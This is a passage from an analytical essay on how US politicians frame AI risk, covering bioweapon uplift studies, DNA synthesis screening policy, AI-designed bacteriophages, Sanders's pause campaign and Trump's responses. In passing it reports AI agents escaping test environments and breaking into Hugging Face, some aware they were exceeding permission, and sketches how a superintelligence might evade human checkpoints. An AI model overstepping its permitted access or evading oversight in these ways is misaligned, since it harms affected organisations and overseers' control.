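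In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, Titus (2023) told the forum that nobody had measured the risk properly. He had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology and sat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), whose members include serving legislators.

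He had spoken to many of the people testing whether chatbots could help with a biological weapon. In every assessment he had seen, the models could pull together information an attacker might find useful. Each time, he asked how much of that information was already on the internet and how much the model added to the existing risk. As far as he knew, nobody had made that comparison.

Titus was asking about uplift, which is central to Amodei's claim that certain steps take knowledge a search engine won't provide. Amodei had not shown the public a test comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only a search engine, and without one it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributes.

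Titus also described a doomsday scenario that he thought everyone was ignoring, in which frightened governments restrict the use of AI in biology and people die because the drugs that would have saved them arrive late or never. He had no more measurements for this scenario than Amodei had published for his. Still, he accepted that underestimating the danger would also be a mistake. He supported better screening by DNA companies because a dangerous sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and the people he was criticizing could agree with him on that.

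### The screening framework

Synthesis screening was already becoming federal policy. In his executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, Biden directed the government to reduce the misuse of synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA and RNA made to order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a framework for screening synthesis orders the following April.

The framework worked through federal research funding, so it did not cover buyers without it. According to the Belfer Center's 2026 policy report *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, federal rules have improved screening for government-funded research but do not bind every private company that makes DNA. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had raised the problem with a Senate subcommittee nine days after Biden signed the order. He wanted Congress to let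 the health department require all buyers, regardless of funding, to use a supplier that screens.

Even the partial policy then stalled. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In May he issued his own order on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days, until August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. On June 24, 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP's director that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. Trump's order did not ask for an end to screening, so the delay looks more like neglect than opposition.

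### Rival companies ask for a law

Ossoff was following up on the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter of June 4 in which Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Other signatories included the heads of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, as well as biologists, former defence officials and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. NSCEB (2026), the commission on which Titus had served, publicized the letter in its newsletter and counted 69 signatories.

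Sellers would have to screen orders and customers, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the screening. Companies that make the synthesis machines would have similar duties.

The signatories mentioned AI's high scores on virology questions but called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They saw a "real possibility" that a lack of knowledge would hold attackers back less in future. They also wrote that people can support screening whatever their view of AI, because scientists have worried about mail-order DNA for decades.

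News coverage was less careful. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article about the letter, ran under a headline in which the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons. The executives may believe this, but they did not write it in the letter.

Ossoff's letter also omits some of the caution, quoting the "real possibility" but not the "genuinely mixed" evidence. He wrote that AI can now develop synthetic nucleic acid, which blurs the distinction between proposing a sequence, which AI can do, and making it, which still requires a laboratory. Of the two studies he cited, one, from 2022, was about designing toxic molecules, a chemical danger that DNA screening would not stop. The other fits his argument better because it examined how well screening handles AI-designed proteins.

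Senator Jon Ossoff's questions were more precise than his summary of the science. He asked OSTP whether it had replaced the framework and, if not, when it would, what powers it needed from Congress, and whether existing oversight was good enough. He wanted answers by July 17. He presented this to voters as one more way of protecting them. His office's press release, *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, follows the bioweapons warning with his work against apps that create fake nude images and criminals who prey on children online.

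Republicans have taken up the issue too. Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a screening bill with Klobuchar in February 2026. In 2023, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed legislation to assess the health security risks of AI. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, served on the biotechnology commission with Titus. Staff from the offices of Schumer and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, attended a 2025 expert meeting on the subject. Klobuchar has changed most noticeably, since she left the discussion of bioweapons to others at the 2023 hearing.

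### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Many Republicans see another biological danger in gain-of-function research, which they blame for COVID-19. This research gives an organism or virus new or stronger abilities, sometimes including the ability to spread, so that scientists can study them. Trump's May 2025 order, which set the 90-day deadline for the screening framework, also restricted federal funding for such research.

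Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, compared AI development to gain-of-function research in the Washington Examiner piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He argued that AI developers, like the virologists before them, are advancing a dangerous technology without clear restraint, and he called the Hugging Face break-in AI's version of a lab leak. He treated it as settled that gain-of-function research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though scientists still dispute this.

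The comparison makes a different point from the bioweapons warning. Borelli was mainly worried about reckless experts and accidents. He did not mention terrorists, and he mentioned biological systems only as a possible source of a future shock. Trump had banned federal funding for gain-of-function research in July 2026, but Borelli called that approach too extreme for AI and asked instead for compulsory incident reports and, perhaps, "speed limits".

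Borelli never served in Congress, and the senators who spoke about bioweapons used other comparisons or made none. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that AI always made him think of nuclear physics, which led to both bombs and power stations. Ossoff discussed Trump's 2025 order at length without mentioning gain-of-function research.

### Can a chatbot turn a beginner into a virologist?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison that Titus wanted. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block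 dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to model the work of making a virus.

Only four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of the chatbots' effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

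Other results suggest that the chatbots helped somewhat. People with chatbots did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. They also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which they had committed to measuring in advance.

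Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, those with chatbots thought less and less of them, while those without became surer that a chatbot would have helped.

The effect was much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which beginners answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with chatbots got more than 17%. Accuracy a little more than tripled, though the paper gives the improvement as 4.16 times because it compares odds. The chatbots made no clear difference on one virology test in which everyone received the key scientific paper, perhaps because finding the right source was what beginners couldn't do alone.

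Politicians are right when they say that chatbots make amateurs better at answering questions about dangerous biology, but they go well beyond the evidence if they say that anybody with a chatbot can now make a virus.

The laboratory trial took place two years after Amodei's testimony, at the start of the 2025–2026 period for which he had predicted a risk. Its results suggest that the models of 2025 had not supplied all the missing pieces, at least for beginners. They don't refute his forecast, because the trial did not include the models of 2026. Amodei had also spoken of AI widening the range of people who could mount an attack. That range might include trained biologists who lack one particular skill, and a study of undergraduates can't show whether AI would help them.

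In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, so its concern seems to have been help with weapons that experts already understand. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its focus on well-resourced attackers differs from politicians' warnings about lone amateurs.

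The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes the meeting that Schumer's and Houlahan's staff attended. One participant complained about the lag in testing, saying that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. The report advises policymakers to avoid overconfidence, whether in assuming that an impressive answer on a screen will work in a laboratory or in assuming that today's obstacles will last.

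### The viruses that AI designed

Besides worrying about beginners with chatbots, the experts at that meeting feared that specialized design tools would extend what skilled people can do. The best-known example of such a tool appeared in the journal Science in August 2026. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports using AI to write the complete genomes of new viruses, some of which worked.

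The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and are harmless to people. Doctors can use them to treat bacterial infections. CIDRAP's news brief *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports that some combinations of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to similar natural ones. The developers had deliberately trained the software without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants.

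The tool was also inefficient. It produced thousands of candidate genomes, but only 16 of the about 300 that the researchers made and tested worked. Simon Jackson, who studies bacteriophages as treatments at Waikato University, put the success rate at about 5% in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. He also noted that half of the working viruses had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution had improved on the AI's designs.

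The team had posted an earlier version, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025, and Bengio and colleagues had discussed the result in their February report. The journal's peer review gave the work some added credibility, but anyone who saw the August headlines as a sudden leap on top of the Hugging Face news was mistaking an old result for a new one. Sanders has since used the study in his own warnings.

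Experts disagreed about how worried to be. Inglesby and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke wrote in an accompanying commentary that AI can now compose viral genomes and that no rules exist to steer it safely. They want developers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data, and said nobody should use this approach to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the tool less risky than ordinary chatbots because someone has to test each design in a laboratory and most fail.

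García Ojalvo is right about the present obstacle, and Inglesby and Hanke are right about what the study leaves open. Nobody has shown that AI can design a virus that makes people ill. But these developers chose not to train their model on such viruses, so its record with bacteriophages can't show that the task is impossible. Politicians can fairly cite the study as evidence that AI can design a simple working virus. To cite it as evidence that AI can design a pandemic is to assume the step that nobody has demonstrated. (Inglesby testified in 2023, signed the June letter and co-wrote the commentary, so he, like Bengio, is easy to count three times.)

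### Why both parties accept this warning

A legislator can believe AI-assisted bioweapons are a threat without believing anything strange about AI, because the attacker is a person and everybody already accepts that some people want to kill strangers. Thorstad's objection to the loss-of-control argument, that nobody has shown why an AI would seek power so strongly, does not apply here. The crime is also already established in law, since Congress made it illegal to develop or possess biological agents as weapons in 1989.

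Members of Congress also have their own reasons to remember bioterrorism, because in 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to two senators and several news outlets, and five people died. Such attacks are extremely rare, making up 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks in a study Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. But politicians can use the anthrax letters to illustrate the danger without turning to science fiction, and voters have known what a pandemic is since 2020.

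The anthrax case is an awkward precedent for the AI warning because the man the FBI blamed was a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. He already had the expertise that a chatbot is supposed to supply, and he did not need to order DNA.

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, the conservative-leaning think tank that helped organize the June letter, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the remedy, compulsory screening, was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". It would require DNA sellers to do what many already do. Titus and Kapoor could both support it while doubting the case about AI, and Republicans who dislike regulating AI can vote for it because it doesn't regulate AI.

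AI companies can like DNA screening rules for the same reason. In 2023, Amodei asked Congress for tests that might have slowed his own industry. In the June letter, he and his rivals asked for rules that apply to a different industry. Other measures might also reduce the danger, but the one they united behind costs their companies almost nothing. Their motives need not be cynical. DNA manufacturers signed too, and those that already pay for screening presumably want their competitors to pay for it as well.

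Screening DNA orders is also only one layer of protection. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also wanted safeguards on the AI models, early detection of outbreaks and better preparation for an attack that succeeds. The Belfer Center report recommends that outside auditors check the models under government standards. The parties disagree again on measures like these. When Common Dreams covered the bacteriophage study, it blamed the missing rules on Trump, congressional Republicans and the industry's lobbyists. Ossoff ended his questions to OSTP by asking whether the country needs a new agency with legal authority over AI, which Blumenthal had wanted in 2023. The parties' agreement about DNA orders probably doesn't extend to creating such an agency.

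## How Bernie Sanders joined the two dangers

Most politicians who warn about bioweapons want a narrow remedy, such as checks on DNA orders. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on August 10, 2026, Bernie Sanders used the same danger to argue for a much broader one, a pause in AI development. The letter opened with new viruses, then covered escaped AI models, scientists' warnings, the companies' own promises and a comparison with nuclear weapons, and closed with his demand for the pause (Sanders, 2026).

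Sanders could not force the companies to comply. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, the first report of the letter, judged that a bill from a progressive like him was unlikely to pass in that Congress and expected public pressure instead. Entman's four parts of a frame show how Sanders built that pressure.

| Step in the letter | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
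| New viruses | Bioweapons that kill tens of millions | "The wrong hands" | None | None |
| Escaped models | Models that hack other companies | Companies that lose control of them | "A clear violation of federal law" | None |
| Scientists' warnings | Systems that outrun human understanding | Very fast progress | None | An international "pause button" |
| Broken promises | AI has crossed a "critical" threshold | Companies that keep "racing ahead" | "A betrayal" | Companies keep their word |
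| Nuclear comparison | Something like a "doomsday device" | None | None | None |
| Demand | Machines "that humans cannot control" | The three companies | None | A pause, or the Senate steps in |

In the first row, new viruses are dangerous because an attacker might use them, but Sanders then blamed the companies and did not mention the attacker again. He also told the executives that it was "not too late to avoid disaster". This gives a frightened reader a reason to act, which is the motivation that Benford and Snow add to Entman's scheme.

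### Checking the letter

Sanders wrote that the world had learned "this week" that AI had created new viruses for the first time. The result was already eleven months old, and he left out that the viruses were bacteriophages, which are harmless to people. He claimed only that in the wrong hands this type of work "could" lead to bioweapons, a forecast nobody can call false. But a reader who doesn't know what kind of viruses these were will think the danger is much closer than the study shows.

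Sanders's account of escaped models holds up for OpenAI but is weaker for Anthropic and Meta, whose models got out through badly configured tests. He also called the OpenAI break-in a clear violation of federal law, but that isn't clear. The main federal hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended this. A prosecutor might still find another way to charge the company.

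For the warnings, Sanders quoted Bengio and then "the top scientists at the companies you lead", who he said had called for a pause button. He apparently meant an appeal by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who can't all be top scientists. According to Axios, they wanted the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. An employee who backed that effort could easily oppose a halt that applied to three companies and left Google and Chinese developers free to continue.

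The accusation of broken promises is harder to dismiss, because Sanders quoted the companies' own words, but he oversimplified each case. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Sanders quoted the old promise as if it were still in force. He could have said, more harshly and more accurately, that Anthropic had abandoned the promise because it didn't want to fall behind.

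In 2025, OpenAI promised that if its AI reached a "critical" level of danger, it would halt development until it had strong safeguards. On August 7, three days before Sanders's letter, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Sanders wrote that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold", but OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had reached the level until September 1, three weeks after the letter. He also left out the word "cybersecurity", so a reader could think the threshold covered runaway AI and pathogens too. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release in the meantime. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether its safeguards were strong enough, which OpenAI judged for itself because the promise was voluntary.

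Meta had promised to stop if it found that a model had reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. Sanders gave no evidence that either condition had been met.

He then quoted John Ratcliffe, the CIA's appointed director, who had said in June that the most capable models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Ratcliffe, who was speaking at an Amazon conference, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Sanders and treated the comparison as a reason to stay ahead of America's enemies. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* reports him saying that the country can't wait for a risk-free approach: "We have to move fast, we have to be aggressive".

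Sanders's use of the quotation was partly fair, though. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* describes Ratcliffe's remark as a tacit defence of the Trump administration's control over the release of powerful models. On June 12 the government had used an export control to force Anthropic to cut off access to its two strongest models, and two weeks later it had restored access to only one of them, for a small group of American partners. Ratcliffe and Sanders seem to agree that companies shouldn't release such models as they please, but they disagree about whether anybody should be racing to build them.

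When Sanders demanded a pause, he didn't say how long it should last, which kinds of AI it should cover or what would end it. But the bill he announced in September would pause "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

### Would a pause deal with both dangers?

A pause would address the loss-of-control danger fairly well, because nobody can lose control of the far more capable systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear if those systems are never built. It would work only while it lasted and only where developers observed it. It would have to cover testing as well as training, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were existing models that OpenAI was testing.

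It fits the pathogen danger less well. A university team designed the bacteriophages with a specialized genome model and could have continued even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all paused. An attacker could also keep using models that people have already downloaded, because no company can recall them.

A pause would still give some protection against bioweapons. In the 2025 laboratory trial, chatbots gave beginners little measurable help with making a virus. If that is still roughly true, freezing general AI at its present level would keep the task difficult for beginners. It would also stop AI agents from getting better at running design tools for people who can't run them alone. The less dangerous today's models are, the more protection a pause would preserve. But a pause is a drastic way to get that protection, and Sanders did not ask in the letter for the less drastic remedy, compulsory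 screening of DNA orders.

Sanders's warning about viruses therefore did more to frighten his readers than to support the pause he wanted. Someone who finds the bioweapons warning convincing but the loss-of-control warning far-fetched has good reason to want screening and much less reason to want a pause.

### The Cato Institute's reply

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, answered the letter three days later. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, argues that Sanders had lumped together events that have little to do with each other and don't justify a pause. (He also names Google as a recipient, when it was Meta.)

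Londoño blames people for the Anthropic and Meta incidents. The testers had designed an exercise without internet access but provided it by mistake, and Anthropic said that its model treated the real systems it found "as part of the exercise". He concedes that the OpenAI case is stronger, and compares that model to the monkey's paw, the charm in a horror story that grants wishes in ways their owner never wanted. He still thinks the right response is to build better test environments. He writes that defenders learned from the attack where they were weak, and that they would lose their lead during a pause because a well-staffed group of criminals can make up for a weaker model with more labour.

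Londoño thinks the viruses are an even worse example for Sanders, because they might help treat drug-resistant infections. He warns that a pause would stop such discoveries, along with AI's benefits for farmers, young entrepreneurs and public services.

Human error is a weak defence, however. If one wrong setting can put a capable model on the open internet, where it attacks real organisations, everyone's safety depends on testers never making a mistake. Regulators expect chemical plants to survive their workers' mistakes. Londoño's remedy is better containment. A supporter of a pause can accept that and ask why companies should build stronger models before the containment works, which he doesn't explain. He also wrote two weeks before OpenAI published its agents' reasoning, which showed that some of them, unlike a monkey's paw, had recognised that they were probably exceeding their permission.

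His argument about attackers is harder to answer. If three American companies stopped and everyone else continued, the companies' lead would shrink, and so would any advantage defenders get from having the best models first. Sanders could reply that he also wants an international agreement, but in the letter he asked the companies to stop without one.

On medicine, Londoño makes the same mistake as Sanders. He treats the bacteriophage study as though it depended on the three companies, but the scientists could have continued even if all three had paused. Farmers and public agencies could also have kept using the models they already had. Londoño can fairly say that "Pause AI development", taken literally, would stop the scientists too, and Sanders alone was responsible for that reading.

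### Jobs and billionaires came first

Sanders had been warning about AI for months before the letter, but mostly about other dangers. In a Guardian article from late 2025, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he first asked whether a few billionaires should control the technology, then asked about jobs, democracy, friendship, the environment and war. He asked whether machines could take control only at the end, recalling HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a television interview that December, he said the "science fiction fear of AI running the world" was "not quite so outrageous", according to Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*.

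In a Senate speech on February 25, 2026, Sanders again spent most of his time on jobs and billionaires. He admitted that he had failed physics in college and relied on Hinton for the claim that people could lose control of AI (Congressional Record, 2026). He proposed a ban on new data centres, which he said would give the country time to make AI safe, protect workers and the environment, and hold down electricity bills. A month later, he quoted Anthropic's chatbot Claude to the Senate on threats to privacy, adding that he didn't know "if you are supposed to quote AI" (Congressional Record, 2026).

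Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a panel on AI's threat to human survival that Sanders held at the Capitol on the evening of April 29. The panel included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, joined online. All four agreed that Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher.

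Sanders chose the panel, so its agreement is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. The Chinese guests were more useful to him, because opponents of a pause often say that China would never slow down. Xue called the idea of a race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative". His remark was encouraging but did not commit the Chinese government to anything, and he also said that tension between the countries had helped keep international efforts fragmented.

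At the panel, Sanders said that countries had worked together on nuclear weapons and pandemics and could do the same on AI. Afterwards, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he cited the arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated and asked Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence.

Sanders's June 22 Senate speech described his plan for the public to own half the stock of the major AI companies and included only one sentence about AI functioning independently of human control (Congressional Record, 2026). The August letter was a departure, as it opened with bioweapons, which he had not raised in the February or June speeches, and did not mention jobs or oligarchs.

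Sanders returned to the subject of oligarchs on September 3. In Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. They gave one sentence to the new viruses and far more space to OpenAI's agents, including messages the agents had sent one another. They also extended the nuclear comparison to penalties. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar likened to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

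On September 15, CBS News asked him whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons. No, he said, the potential danger of AI was "probably greater", as Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls* reports. Nuclear weapons can already kill huge numbers of people in minutes, and no existing AI can do that. Sanders was on firmer ground if he meant the worst case, because a nuclear war might leave survivors and a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would not. But a danger also depends on how likely the worst case is, which nobody knows. The comparison is awkward for his treaty as well. Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it onto a disk. (The large collections of chips that developers need to train one are harder to hide.)

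### The "national emergency" speech

On December 2 he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He said his greatest concern was what advanced AI might do to "the very future of the human race", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He still talked about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but the question he had raised last in the Guardian was now the main one. News accounts of the speech do not mention bioweapons.

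Events explain part of this change. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation kept loss of control in the news for months, while the virus study was in the news for about a week. But loss of control also fits Sanders's message better. In his speeches about jobs he blames Musk, Zuckerberg and other billionaires, and he can blame the same men for machines that nobody can control. Bioweapons don't fit that message as well because the attacker would be a terrorist.

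Sanders took most of his evidence from other people. "I am not an expert," he said, and Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk among those he quoted. He also complained that critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the "decency" and "honesty" of billionaires, including Musk. It is consistent for Sanders to quote Musk and distrust him if he finds a man's warnings about his own product more believable than his reassurances.

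Sanders suggested that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). None of the accounts of the speech gives evidence that AI caused the disruptions. He also said there would be uproar over a toy that killed children, and that health inspectors would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick. But inspectors usually close a restaurant after somebody falls ill, and the disaster he fears hasn't happened. New medicines would have been a better comparison, because companies must show a medicine is safe before selling it.

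By then the companies had moved some way towards Sanders's position. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Common Dreams overstated this when it reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that OpenAI would raise those limits as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

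Sanders admitted in the speech that his critics might be right that AI would turn out well without any safeguards from Congress. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said. That argument is hard to refute because it depends only on catastrophe being possible, but it leaves out the drawbacks of safeguards. Sanders said that AI could help with health care and scientific research. A long pause might delay some of those benefits, and he did not say how much delay he would accept.

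## How opponents of these warnings answer them

Sanders's view that it is better to be safe than sorry makes sense only if the danger is real and slowing down would reduce it. His opponents dispute both points. Some politicians also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms.

### Trump's "hoax" posts

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay warning of bioterrorism and loss of control, and Altman and Musk backed his call to slow AI development. Trump responded on September 14 in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", no different from the Russia investigation or his two impeachments. In another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the thought of robots marching into American cities. He said the people who feared AI had recently feared climate change, and he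 claimed, without offering evidence, that they would turn out to be working for somebody who did not have the country's interests in mind.

Trump objected by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. One partial precedent is Philip Morris, which supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals complained that the law would protect the lead of its Marlboro brand. The precedent suggests a better objection than Trump's, which is that big AI companies may want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Vice President JD Vance had raised this at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that governments should ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules.

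Self-interest of that kind could explain the warnings from Amodei and Altman, but not those from Coxon, who gave up his equity, or from academics such as Russell who don't sell chatbots.

In RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic commentator read the posts as also arguing that people who predict doom are generally wrong. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster. But Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and past failures justify lowering that figure, not setting it at zero. The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. And some predictions fail because people act on them, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

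Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the industry's fears were overstated. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, went further and called the people who hold them a "doomsday cult", Gulf News reported. That label has no bearing on whether they are right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a sceptical argument that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. A superintelligence would need electricity, chips and factories, which people control. To kill on a large scale, it would also need access to weapons. People could refuse it any of these or switch it off. They could also follow the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice not to build doomsday computers.

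Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because a system far cleverer than people would also be better at persuading them and at making money to buy what it needed. The earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system at all, looks much safer. But it works only if a government is willing to use it, and Swoboda and colleagues note that calling for a pause is one way to do so. The sceptic's most reassuring argument therefore gives some support to a pause, which Trump rejects.

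### One strong president

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his administration had already stopped AI "people", naming Amodei, from doing bad things, and that it had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social, Dropping Nine Posts* (2026) reproduces these claims.

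Trump was right that he had used such power, since the government forced Anthropic to cut off two models in June. That action is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". So is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order from the same month in which Trump wrote that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". Many people believe that criminals and spies with powerful models are a real danger and runaway machines are not. That view would reconcile his words and actions, but in his posts he dismissed AI takeover together with "all other things bad".

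A president's judgement is also an odd safeguard to rely on alone, because it changes at elections and works only if the president learns of a problem in time. OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and no president could have acted on that finding before then.

Trump repeated his position to the UN General Assembly on September 22. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. He also complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The aim was to improve the technology's image with a public that associates it with lost jobs and high electricity bills, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which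 printed the order's text.

Trump's new term for AI makes the debate harder to follow because researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. Trump's science adviser has to propose a new definition to Congress. In the meantime, voters who see the term on a federal website may think that Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, wants to ban government chatbots that answer passport questions.

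Trump said he wanted to encourage superintelligence, but he was probably talking about the AI that companies already sell. Common Dreams judged from the speech that he did not know the term's technical meaning. Casar, who sponsored the ban with Sanders, replied as if Trump did know it. Experts warn that superintelligence could kill countless people, Casar said, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

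### What Trump conceded in the accord

On September 29, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and "alignment" in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an outside auditor must each check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board must receive the reports and make sure any faults are fixed.

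Fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump signed an accord that treats both dangers as worth guarding against. It covers biosecurity, which is the misuse danger, and models that break into computer systems when nobody intended them to, which is a loss of control in the looser sense of the term. The accord's wording on these break-ins closely fits what OpenAI's agents did in July. By agreeing to outside auditors, the signatories also accepted that the public should not have to take a company's word about its own safety. They wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

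They did not concede that AI could cause human extinction or that anybody should slow down. Amodei came closest, saying at the White House that day that the technology "has very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

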